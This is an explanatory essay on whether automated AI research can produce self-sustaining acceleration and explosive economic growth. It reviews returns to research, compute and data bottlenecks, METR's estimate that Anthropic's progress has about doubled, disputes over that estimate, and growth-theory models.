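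Hardly anyone has measured this limit. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem for the same length of time. They could, for instance, try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers already compete to train quickly. The point at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work would show how much parallel research is possible today. Without a fixed time, the experimenters could confuse overcrowding with the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

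### Gains that need larger training runs

All the models so far assume that a gain in algorithmic efficiency saves the same share of compute whatever the AI model's size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) found that this is wrong for the most important recent improvements.

Researchers set out to explain an earlier estimate that algorithms for language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements one at a time from a small modern model and measured how much more compute it then needed to predict text equally well. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the tested changes made the model 7.9 times more efficient than the older design, compared with the 21.7 times expected from multiplying their separate gains.

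Comparing designs at different sizes revealed the missing gains. The transformer, the design introduced in 2017 that most language models now use, improved faster with extra compute than the older LSTM network. It was about 8 times as efficient at a low standard of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023 gives an early transformer a 352-fold advantage over the LSTM. A better balance between model size and training data contributes another factor of 3.7, and the changes that help equally at every scale contribute only 2.6. Multiplied together, these factors give a total gain of about 3,360-fold. Measured in logarithms, 88 percent of that gain depends on scale. For very small training runs, the total gain over the period might be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from a decade of Moore's Law.

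These figures rely on a long extrapolation. The largest model tested had 29 million parameters, and the total is sensitive to how well LSTMs would have performed at sizes nobody trains. Gundlach and colleagues also did not test improvements in data or newer methods for training models to reason. The direction of the result is more certain than its size. Cunningham and colleagues accept the result as conclusive evidence against the usual formula, in which capability is A times training compute.

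In the appendix to their paper they replace it with a deliberately extreme one. If C is capability and T is training compute,

C = min(A, T) × T.

Suppose that T is fixed at 100. Raising A from 10 to 100 raises C from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A to 1,000, or to a million, has no further effect, because the training runs are too small to use the better algorithms. At that point only more compute helps, and with A already high, ten times as much compute gives a hundred times the capability. Under this formula, automated researchers could keep discovering better algorithms, but their successors would stop improving if the stock of chips stayed fixed.

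One reply, in the same appendix, is that companies may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they kept building larger ones. If compute were fixed, they would have reason to look for algorithms that work better in small runs, as academic laboratories already do. Economists call this directed technical change. The reply is plausible, but the history is not very encouraging, because academics have had small budgets, and so a reason to search for such algorithms, throughout the period in which Gundlach and colleagues found only modest gains at small scale. But those academics did not have millions of AI researchers to help them.

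Scale also makes progress harder to measure. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of transformers that use a newer design called a mixture of experts and are trained with more compute each year. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63 percent a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays constant at twice the baseline when measured against ordinary transformers. Any estimate of the return to research therefore depends on the choice of baseline, because its numerator is the growth of algorithmic efficiency.

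### Why greater capability is not enough

Another problem with the idea equation is that it treats the number of researchers as a substitute for talent. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI points out that, under this equation, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. His model therefore splits AI progress into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, the amount of work that each unit of compute produces on those tasks.

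Progress in AI capability cannot make up for a lack of progress in efficiency, or the reverse. A company might have 100 human researchers and enough chips to run the equivalent of 1,000 more. If AI learns to do a larger share of the tasks but becomes no more efficient, the same chips have to cover more tasks, and the company's research capacity can never exceed the equivalent of 1,100 researchers. Capability gains make better use of the AI workforce but do not enlarge it. Since a workforce of constant size progresses more and more slowly as ideas get harder to find, capability gains alone cannot sustain an acceleration.

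If half the tasks still need people, efficiency gains alone fail because those people become the bottleneck. With Tadepalli's central value of 0.61 for the elasticity of substitution between tasks, even infinitely efficient AI would limit the company to the capacity of about 590 researchers.

Research has two returns, one for efficiency and one for capability, and both must exceed one for an explosion. Tadepalli estimates the return for efficiency by dividing efficiency's yearly growth by the growth in research staff, which gives 1.07. He measures capability using METR's estimates of the length of tasks that AI can complete and the spread of task lengths in its tests. Each doubling of the length of tasks that AI can complete automates roughly 60 percent of the work that remained for humans, which gives a return of 3.45. In a simulation that varied the uncertain inputs, both returns exceeded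 one in 49 percent of runs. Tadepalli warns against treating this as the probability of an explosion, because he chose the input ranges to cover the published estimates.

Efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80 percent of the runs. This result depends heavily on how fast efficiency has grown, and estimates of that growth differ by a factor of more than ten. If Tadepalli had relied only on the fall in the cost of running models at a given level of performance, the efficiency return would be about 1.4, compared with about 0.1 if he had used only the gains that Gundlach and colleagues found to be independent of scale. He calculates that knowing this growth rate would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model.

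His definition of capability is narrower than the everyday one. An AI that becomes far better than any human at choosing experiments counts as more *efficient* rather than more capable, because humans could already do that task. So the result does not mean that smarter AI researchers would make no difference. The model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments, and including it would make an explosion harder. AI never automates all of research in the model, so the model does not apply to a company where it has.

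### Data and money

Data could also limit self-improvement. One participant in the interviews saw no limit except perhaps data, which "determines the ceiling of where self-improvement can get you". Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument by the researcher Beren Millidge that most of what people call algorithmic progress is really progress in data, such as better filtering of web text. If so, AI researchers who invent better algorithms would be working on the less important source of progress.

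The evidence on how much better data improves efficiency is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues describe a large comparison that reported a tenfold efficiency gain from one carefully filtered dataset, but most of the older web datasets were within a factor of three of each other. A threefold difference is too small to account for most of the gains since 2012. The comparison does not cover the data that companies now produce for later stages of training, such as problems with checkable answers. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering web text gives a one-time gain, but that the supply of these newer kinds of data could grow.

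AI can also help to produce data. Ho and Whitfill mention checking and filtering examples, writing more varied problems, and building the simulated environments in which models practise. A loop could therefore improve AI through better data as well as better algorithms. It would probably work best where a computer can tell a good answer from a bad one. Where a model can learn a skill only from real-world results, such as how a patient responds to a treatment over several years, it would still have to wait for those results.

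Money matters because many of these limits are limits on compute. A company that lacked chips for experiments, or whose algorithms needed larger training runs, could buy more chips. The compute used for training has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to figures collected by Cunningham and colleagues. Part of that growth came from better chips, but much of it came from higher spending, and spending cannot grow faster than the economy for long. A budget that starts at 0.1 percent of a country's output and triples every year would exceed the country's entire output in less than seven years if output stayed constant. Basil Halperin, one of Cunningham's coauthors, calls this running "out of GDP".

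Investors or voters could stop the growth much earlier. AI companies fund much of their spending with outside investment rather than revenue, so that spending depends on what investors expect. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026, according to a count in *The Economist* that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

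The economic reply is that better models would bring in revenue to buy more compute, which would produce still better models. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, include this loop in their model and find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if AI automates tasks fast enough. Unlike the software-only explosion, this loop lets the stock of chips grow, but its speed is limited by the time it takes to build physical infrastructure such as power stations, whereas an algorithm can be copied in seconds.

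### When AI improves only the easy parts

AI agents do best where they can check their own work, and some parts of AI development are much easier to check than others. An agent can measure within minutes whether a change makes a program run faster, but it may need a large training run to find out whether a new model design is better.

Cunningham and colleagues show how this could produce a temporary spurt of growth. Suppose that training requires two processes and that AI helps to improve only one of them. If A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two, and their compute costs add up, overall efficiency is given by

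1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂.

Suppose the process AI cannot improve uses 10 units of compute and the other uses 90, so that A₁ is 10, A₂ is about 1.1 and A is 1. AI then repeatedly halves the compute the second process uses. The first halving takes six months, and each later one takes 30 percent less time than the one before, which is a strong acceleration.

| Halving | Time it takes (months) | Total cost afterwards | Overall efficiency (A) | Growth in A, as a yearly rate |
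|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6 | 55 | 1.8 | 3.3-fold |
| 2nd | 4.2 | 32.5 | 3.1 | 4.5-fold |
| 3rd | 2.9 | 21.3 | 4.7 | 5.7-fold |
| 4th | 2.1 | 15.6 | 6.4 | 6.0-fold |
| 5th | 1.4 | 12.8 | 7.8 | 5.2-fold |
| 6th | 1.0 | 11.4 | 8.8 | 4.0-fold |
| 7th | 0.7 | 10.7 | 9.3 | 2.9-fold |

For more than a year, this looks like the beginning of an explosion. Then growth falls, even though AI is improving its part of the work faster than ever, because the other process now accounts for nearly all of the cost. Overall efficiency can never exceed 10. The example somewhat understates the problem, since a slowdown in A would also slow improvement of the AI doing the research. Measurements taken during the first four halvings would show self-sustaining acceleration, but it would be wrong to extrapolate from them.

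A spurt can also end because the part being improved reaches a natural limit. If a program already uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity, no improvement to the program can more than double that use.

There is some evidence that AI agents quickly exhaust the easy improvements. In July 2026 METR compared how much people and AI agents could speed up the training of NanoGPT for the same money. According to Cunningham and colleagues, people spent roughly $2,500 for each 1 percent of speedup. The agents found their first improvements for much less money, but they made little further progress once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. The agents' results come from a single run on one small problem, so a newer model or a better way of organising the agents could produce a different result.

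The interviews with AI researchers suggest the same weakness. Both optimists and sceptics often expected AI to find it harder to come up with research ideas than to carry them out. One participant said that most ideas are mediocre and a small minority matter a great deal. If AI can test mediocre ideas a thousand times faster but rarely thinks of the important ones, it barely affects the second process in the example. The stall would end once AI began to improve that process too, so progress could come in several spurts with pauses between them.

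A loop that does keep accelerating might still have little effect outside AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish *narrow* capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from *broad* ones, which are useful elsewhere in the economy. The loop needs only narrow capabilities. AI could therefore become extraordinarily good at optimising code and proving theorems while improving slowly at running companies or nursing patients, perhaps because data on those jobs remained scarce. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one.

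It is hard to say how long progress on benchmarks could stay separate from progress on other tasks. An AI trying only to raise its benchmark score might discover a way for models to learn new tasks from very few examples. That would let models learn much more from scarce data, and progress could then spread quickly to everything else.

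## Is AI research already accelerating?

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues used public data to estimate whether recursive self-improvement could sustain an acceleration in AI research, and concluded that it probably could not yet. In November, METR estimated from Anthropic's internal data that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Both results can be true, because AI can double the pace of research without causing it to keep accelerating.

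### A calibration from public data

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. In these terms, the condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

return to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × ECI points per unit of efficiency > 1.

They put the return to research at about one. The last term, about 6.5, comes from comparing the ECI scores of many models with their training compute. At that value, doubling the compute adds about 4.5 points to a model's ECI score. If better algorithms work just like extra compute, doubling algorithmic efficiency also adds about 4.5 points.

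The middle term then has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model raised its research productivity by more than about 15 percent.

Nobody has measured this directly, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate from recent data. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, it was still unclear whether AI made programmers faster at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a survey Anthropic published in April 2026, its technical staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. If the uplift rose from one to four over those 16 points, each point added about 9 percent (ln 4 / 16). To reach the threshold over the same 16 points, the uplift would have had to be nearly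 twelvefold (e^(16/6.5)).

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also covers only people's work, and research needs experiments too. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, as Ho and Whitfill estimated for OpenAI, a fourfold uplift raises total effort only 1.6-fold, or 3 percent per point. The survey was also about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so its answers do not quite match the 16 points.

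Other errors could push the result the opposite way. The return to research depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency grows, and Epoch AI warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates of that growth by almost a factor of ten. If research effort triples every year, the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list imply very different thresholds:

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Research effort that each ECI point must add |
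|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (small training runs) | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold (frontier training runs) | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold (the calibration) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10-fold (all stages of development) | 2.1 | 7% |

If growth exceeds about sevenfold a year, the threshold falls below 9 percent and the conclusion reverses. The true growth rate is hard to determine because, as Cunningham and colleagues note, estimates of the compute used to train models since 2024 are uncertain. Researchers usually calculate algorithmic progress as the part of a gain that compute does not explain, so if they have overestimated the compute of recent models, they have underestimated algorithmic progress.

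Research effort may have grown faster too, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

The 9 percent is also an average, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the true figure to be rising. A model that can't write working code adds almost nothing to research, even if it is much better than the previous model. They point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If each of the first eight points added 3 percent and each of the last eight added 15 percent, the average would still be 9 percent, but the newest models would already be at the threshold.

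### How much faster do researchers work?

The fourfold figure can mean several things. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt takes it to mean that AI is as useful as having every technical employee work four times as fast, including in meetings and while thinking. Greenblatt considers this very unlikely. Technical workers in an early 2026 METR survey, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, reported gains of only 1.4- to 2-fold.

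Randomised trials don't rely on people's impressions, but they have become hard to run. METR's trial in the first half of 2025 found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20 percent slower. METR began a larger trial with newer tools that August. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they do not trust the results. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, so the trial probably lost people who gained the most from using it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who signed up, and it could not reliably time developers who ran several AI agents at once.

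In Anthropic's June 2026 essay, Favaro and Clark report that the company's engineers each merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before 2025. They call this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures quantity rather than quality. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that if each line were as good as before, researchers would be more than twice as productive, but AI progress as a whole would speed up by well under a factor of two.

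A simple example shows why the effect shrinks. If code and a researcher's other work count equally, eight times as much code multiplies the researcher's output by the square root of 8, about 2.8. If researchers and experiments also count equally, overall progress speeds up by a factor of the square root of 2.8, about 1.7. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the modelling assumptions behind the estimate.

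Favaro and Clark's other figures, which Tom's Hardware summarises, show very rapid gains on coding. Claude succeeded at 76 percent of the hardest and least specified coding tasks in May 2026, up from 26 percent six months earlier. Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up some training code. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Progress in research judgement looks slower. In a comparison of decisions about what to do next in AI research, Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the Claude models of 2025. These measures have no common scale, but they fit the expectation that AI improves first at work a computer can check.

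### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Another approach is to ask whether the models are improving faster, regardless of how people work. METR did this in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, a team equivalent to two and a half full-time people interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Claude for free.

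The team tracked scores on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025 the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that pace, Anthropic would make about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

The interval covers only statistical error. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests that the 1.4 figure could be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, in which case 1.9 exaggerates the change, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make their scores misleading. Overall, METR judges that the pace has about doubled, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

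A single jump could also look like a faster pace. If the index normally rises by 10 points a year and one unusually good model adds 9 more, progress that year is 1.9 times the normal amount, then returns to 10 points the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone are consistent with this explanation, with Mythos as the jump. Anthropic's unreleased models don't fit it, because they continue along the steeper line. Adding the most recent of them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

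METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025 (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). If AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase from 1 to 1.9 times the old pace, it has raised the pace to about 1.7 times by itself.

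Outsiders cannot check the 80 percent figure because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it did so to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could disclose that there were redactions and which conclusions depended on the redacted evidence. METR wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the disagreement.

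The estimate also applies only to well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Progress on messier work may not have sped up as much. According to the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR said that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it soon might.

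### Anthropic's own risk reports

In its regular risk reports, Anthropic also assesses how much its research is accelerating, and METR has reviewed two of these reports. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and earlier METR research had shown that people answer such questions badly. METR also thought the report's argument overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

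In an August report, Anthropic wrote that AI made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its pace. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests had become too easy to show further gains. In a private version of the report, Anthropic's central estimate was a speedup of just under two times, though it said the overall figure might plausibly exceed two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97 times.

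The uncertainty in these estimates is far larger than 0.03, so the public learned very little from "not yet two". METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

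### How much of the acceleration came from extra chips?

METR ruled out *training* compute as the cause, but not the compute that Anthropic uses for experiments. This is the basis of an objection by Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, which uses a formula from Greenblatt:

software progress = labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

Suppose AI makes each researcher K times as productive. They have K times as many ideas to test, so a company that wants the most progress for its money will also give them about K times the compute. Progress then rises by a factor of K^0.55 × K^0.45, which is K. Measured in logarithms, AI's help to researchers accounts for 55 percent of the gain and extra compute for 45 percent. Applying this split to METR's 80 percent attributes 44 percent of the acceleration to AI and 36 percent to compute.

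The split also changes how much AI must be helping to produce a given speedup. Doubling the pace of software progress takes 3.5 times as much effective labour if research compute is fixed (3.5^0.55 is about 2), but only twice as much if compute also doubles.

The calculation assumes that each extra unit of compute costs the same. If each further chip is harder to get, the company will buy fewer, and AI's share of the credit will be larger. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a machine-written summary of Tadepalli's post, reports that AI's share would reach 80 percent if the marginal cost of compute rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling. Some of METR's interviews support Tadepalli. One Anthropic researcher described being limited only by ideas and compute, no longer by code.

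Tadepalli's 36 percent is an inference about what a sensible company would have done, not a measurement of what Anthropic did. If Anthropic added the compute only because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI indirectly caused that part of the acceleration too. METR's 80 percent and Tadepalli's 44 percent could therefore both be right, as answers to different questions. The extra compute counts as an effect of AI if the question is what would have happened without AI, but not if the question is whether progress would keep speeding up on a fixed stock of chips. Tadepalli concludes from this that limits on research compute would slow the loop.

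The distinction also matters for Anthropic's safety policy. One of the policy's thresholds is crossed if progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if automation, rather than extra compute or other inputs, plausibly explains the speedup. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold (Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*).

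Cotra also argues that a doubling in the pace of AI progress implies a much larger increase in researchers' productivity. Capability depends on training compute as well as algorithms, so the pace of algorithmic progress must have more than doubled, and perhaps as much as tripled. If labour and experiments matter equally, effective labour must have grown by the square of that, or four- to ninefold. Faster progress has also used up the easy ideas sooner, which raises Cotra's estimate to about tenfold. Anthropic's staff have informally reported an uplift of about twelvefold from internal models.

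The match is less impressive than it looks, because squaring a guess of two to three turns a modest uncertainty into a large one, and the calculation assumes that research compute grew no faster than before. If it did, as Tadepalli argues, a much smaller uplift would explain the same acceleration. The calibration by Cunningham and colleagues would also have required a twelvefold uplift over 16 ECI points. But Anthropic's unreleased models presumably score higher than Opus 4.8, which raises the required uplift.

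### A faster pace can still fade

Suppose that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year, and that the return to research is one. Anthropic then introduces an AI system that makes research permanently four times as productive. At first, efficiency grows much faster. But ideas also become harder to find at a faster rate, and staff and chips still grow only threefold a year, so efficiency growth drifts back towards threefold a year, though the level of efficiency stays higher than it would have been without the system.

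To keep efficiency growing ninefold a year, double the old rate on a log scale, research effort would also have to grow ninefold a year. Staff and chips provide a threefold increase, so the uplift from AI would have to triple *every year* just to maintain the new pace, and grow even faster for progress to accelerate further. Cotra makes the same point about diminishing returns but expects AI's help to grow quickly enough, and warns that simple extrapolation would imply superintelligence within a year.

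METR's data can't confirm that extrapolation, because they compare only two periods and so show a single change of pace, whereas a self-sustaining acceleration would keep raising the pace. Anthropic's earlier published estimates, of at least 1.5 and then 1.7, don't establish a rising trend either, because later estimates took in more models and all of them lie within or at the edge of METR's interval. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year, which makes a continued rise more plausible, though Anthropic redacted much of the analysis of bottlenecks.

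Revenue is another misleading sign of acceleration. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the combined growth rate rose largely because Anthropic's share of the total had increased.

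Even so, progress in 2026 was faster than many specialists expected. Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, according to Mowshowitz. In August 2025, for *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, METR asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments) how likely it was that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. The experts' median answer was 20 percent and the superforecasters' was 8 percent. Because ECI scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, METR's later figure of 1.9 can be roughly compared with that threefold rise. Anthropic was perhaps halfway to a tripling a little over a year after the survey, although the question was about AI in general rather than one company.

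Jack Clark's 60 percent forecast is for a different event, AI that can build its own successor, which would not necessarily accelerate progress. The rise from 20 to 60 percent is therefore not a change of opinion about one event.

### What companies could publish

Much of this disagreement comes from a lack of fairly ordinary business data. Cunningham and colleagues list figures that AI companies could measure and release:

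| Figure | What it would help to settle |
|---|---|
| Training compute of models since 2024 | How fast algorithmic efficiency is growing, and so the return to research |
| Research spending on staff, experiments, data and running AI models, over time | How fast research effort is growing, and how much of the acceleration came from extra compute |
| Share of technical advances that AI produced | How far AI has taken over research, rather than just coding |
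| Randomised trials that give researchers more or less capable models | How much each gain in capability raises research productivity |

Spending on running AI models for research may be the most useful of these. Cunningham and colleagues treat a more capable model as equivalent to more copies of the old one, and older estimates suggest that one ECI point is equivalent to about 15 to 30 percent more copies. In a company that spends efficiently, the effect of those copies on total research effort depends on the share of research spending that goes to running models. If that share is 10 percent, one ECI point raises research effort by 1.5 to 3 percent. Reaching the 15 percent threshold would require a share of at least half.

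When Cunningham and colleagues wrote, no AI company had published the share of its research compute that coding agents used. Since that share cannot exceed 100 percent, OpenAI's 100-fold increase means that coding agents used at most 1 percent of its research compute at the start of 2026. They could be using almost any share now.

Anthropic has begun to release some figures of this kind. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their research AI performs, how well they oversee their AI agents, and how they divide their compute. It includes a first set of Anthropic's own numbers, which the company plans to let outside evaluators verify. Regular figures on compute would let economists test Tadepalli's objection. If Anthropic's research compute had grown no faster than before, extra chips could not explain the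 acceleration.

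## Would automated AI research make the whole economy grow explosively?

Faster AI research speeds up economic growth only if AI then does more of the work of producing goods and services, or helps improve other technologies, such as chips and medicines. Growth theorists model these two effects separately because they lead to quite different kinds of growth.

*Explosive growth* is growth whose rate keeps rising, so that output grows faster than any exponential. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson, 2021) uses a simpler threshold of 30 percent a year for the world economy, at which output doubles in less than three years. Growth in the richest countries has been steady for about 150 years, but world growth has sped up greatly over the last 10,000. It sped up because more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. This loop ended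 when richer families stopped having more children. AI could restore it, because a richer economy can build more AI workers.

### Automating production

A standard equation for output is

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α).

Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings and chips) and L is labour. A now stands for the technology of the whole economy, which economists usually measure as total factor productivity, or output per unit of combined labour and capital. The exponent α (alpha) is the elasticity of output with respect to capital, and is about one-third today. Doubling capital without adding workers raises output by only about 26 percent, so investment alone cannot keep an economy growing.

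Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, begin with an older model by the economist Joseph Zeira, in which α is the share of tasks that machines do. Output per person then grows at a long-run rate of g/(1−α), where g is the growth rate of A. Better technology raises output, people invest part of the extra output in machines, and the machines raise output again. This multiplier gets larger as machines take over more tasks:

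| Share of tasks that machines do (α) | Long-run growth if A rises by 1% a year |
|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1.5% |
| 1/2 | 2% |
| 0.9 | 10% |
| 0.95 | 20% |
| 1 | keeps rising |

Two centuries of automation have raised growth much less than this argument implies. Aghion and colleagues suggest that this is because tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution below one. When machines make some goods cheap, people spend a smaller share of their income on them, and the work that still needs people becomes a larger part of the economy. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. In one simulation, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. Growth settles at about 2 percent a year and workers still earn about two-thirds of all income, even as the automated share of tasks approaches 100 percent.

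The result is very different if machines can do every task. Output is then A × K, with no need for labour, and it grows at the rate

g + s × A − d,

where s is the share of output that people invest and d is the share of capital that wears out each year. Suppose that s is 20 percent, d is 5 percent, g is 2 percent and each machine produces half its own cost in output every year, so that A is 0.5. The economy grows by 7 percent a year. Once A has doubled, after 35 years, growth is 17 percent, and after another 35 years it is 37 percent. This is a "Type I" explosion, since output never becomes infinite. It needs no AI researchers at all, only machines that can build and run everything while technology improves at its usual pace.

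### Automating research

Now suppose that people still produce all the goods but machines do all the research. The idea equation becomes

yearly change in A = δ × K^λ × A^(1−β).

Better technology raises output, and higher output pays for more capital. If capital grows in proportion to output, K rises in step with A, and growth accelerates when λ is larger than β. The threshold is a return to research of one, as in the software-only loop, and above it A becomes infinite in finite time. In the software-only loop, better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, whereas here a richer economy buys more machines to do research.

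The return to research for the economy as a whole seems to be far below one. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) put it at about one-third, using estimates from Bloom and colleagues. With a return that low, automating research raises long-run growth without making it explode. If the population grows by 1 percent a year, automation raises the growth rate of technology from 0.33 to 0.5 percent a year.

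The return could be higher for AI than for people. The economists Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu argue that researchers' average ability has fallen as more people have gone into research, and AI companies could avoid this by copying their best model. They estimate that the return would be three-fifths without the fall in ability. Growth in technology would then rise from 0.6 to 1.5 percent a year in the same example, which is a large increase but not explosive.

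A temporary boom could be much larger. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The combined capacity of these chips had been doubling about every ten months. Information-processing equipment accounts for less than 2 percent of US output, so spending on it could rise for some time before the size of the economy limited it.

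Growth can also explode when machines do only part of the work in both production and research. Let ξ (xi) be the elasticity of research progress with respect to capital. In the model of Aghion and colleagues, as Trammell and Korinek restate it, growth explodes if

ξ / (1 − α) > β.

The term 1/(1−α) is the investment multiplier from the table. If machines did half the tasks in production and half in research, the left side would be one. An economy-wide return of one-third implies a β of 3 if researchers never duplicate each other's work, and machines would then have to do more than three-quarters of the tasks in both. (The original proof contained a mistake, which Charles Jones has marked in a corrected copy of the chapter. Trammell found it and supplied a correct proof, so the condition stands.)

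This condition assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly one between tasks. If the elasticity is lower, the tasks still done by humans limit output, and Aghion and colleagues find that growth explodes only if machines can do every task.

### Several kinds of research at once

The return to research varies widely, from about one-third for the economy as a whole to perhaps about one for AI software and about five for chips. Davidson and colleagues therefore model several research sectors, each with its own rate of diminishing returns. In the technological loop, progress in one sector can help the others. For example, better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips let companies run more AI researchers.

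An example with two sectors shows how it works. Ideas get harder to find in both, so growth in each slows down unless research gets more help. Suppose that growth of 1 percent a year in one technology provides enough help to sustain the following growth rates:

| | From 1% growth in software | From 1% growth in chips |
|---|---|---|
| Growth sustained in software | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Growth sustained in chips | 0.4% | 0.6% |

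Software starts out growing by 3 percent a year and chips by 2 percent. If neither helps the other, software's own feedback sustains growth of only 1.8 percent (0.6 × 3) and that of chips only 1.2 percent (0.6 × 2), so both slow down. If they do help each other, the totals are

software: 0.6 × 3 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.6 percent
chips: 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.4 percent.

Both figures are higher than the current growth rates, so both technologies speed up with no increase in human researchers.

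The feedback multiplies both growth rates by the same number, 1.2. Such a number is an *eigenvalue* of the table, and the largest one is the *dominant eigenvalue*. Growth is explosive in this kind of model if the dominant eigenvalue exceeds one, which means the combined feedback is stronger than diminishing returns.

The feedback loop requires better software to improve chips and better chips to improve software. If better software did nothing for chips, the 0.4 in the table would be zero and the dominant eigenvalue would fall to 0.6, no matter how much chips helped software. Cunningham and colleagues make the same point using elasticities. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it, so if any one of them is zero, the loop's strength is zero.

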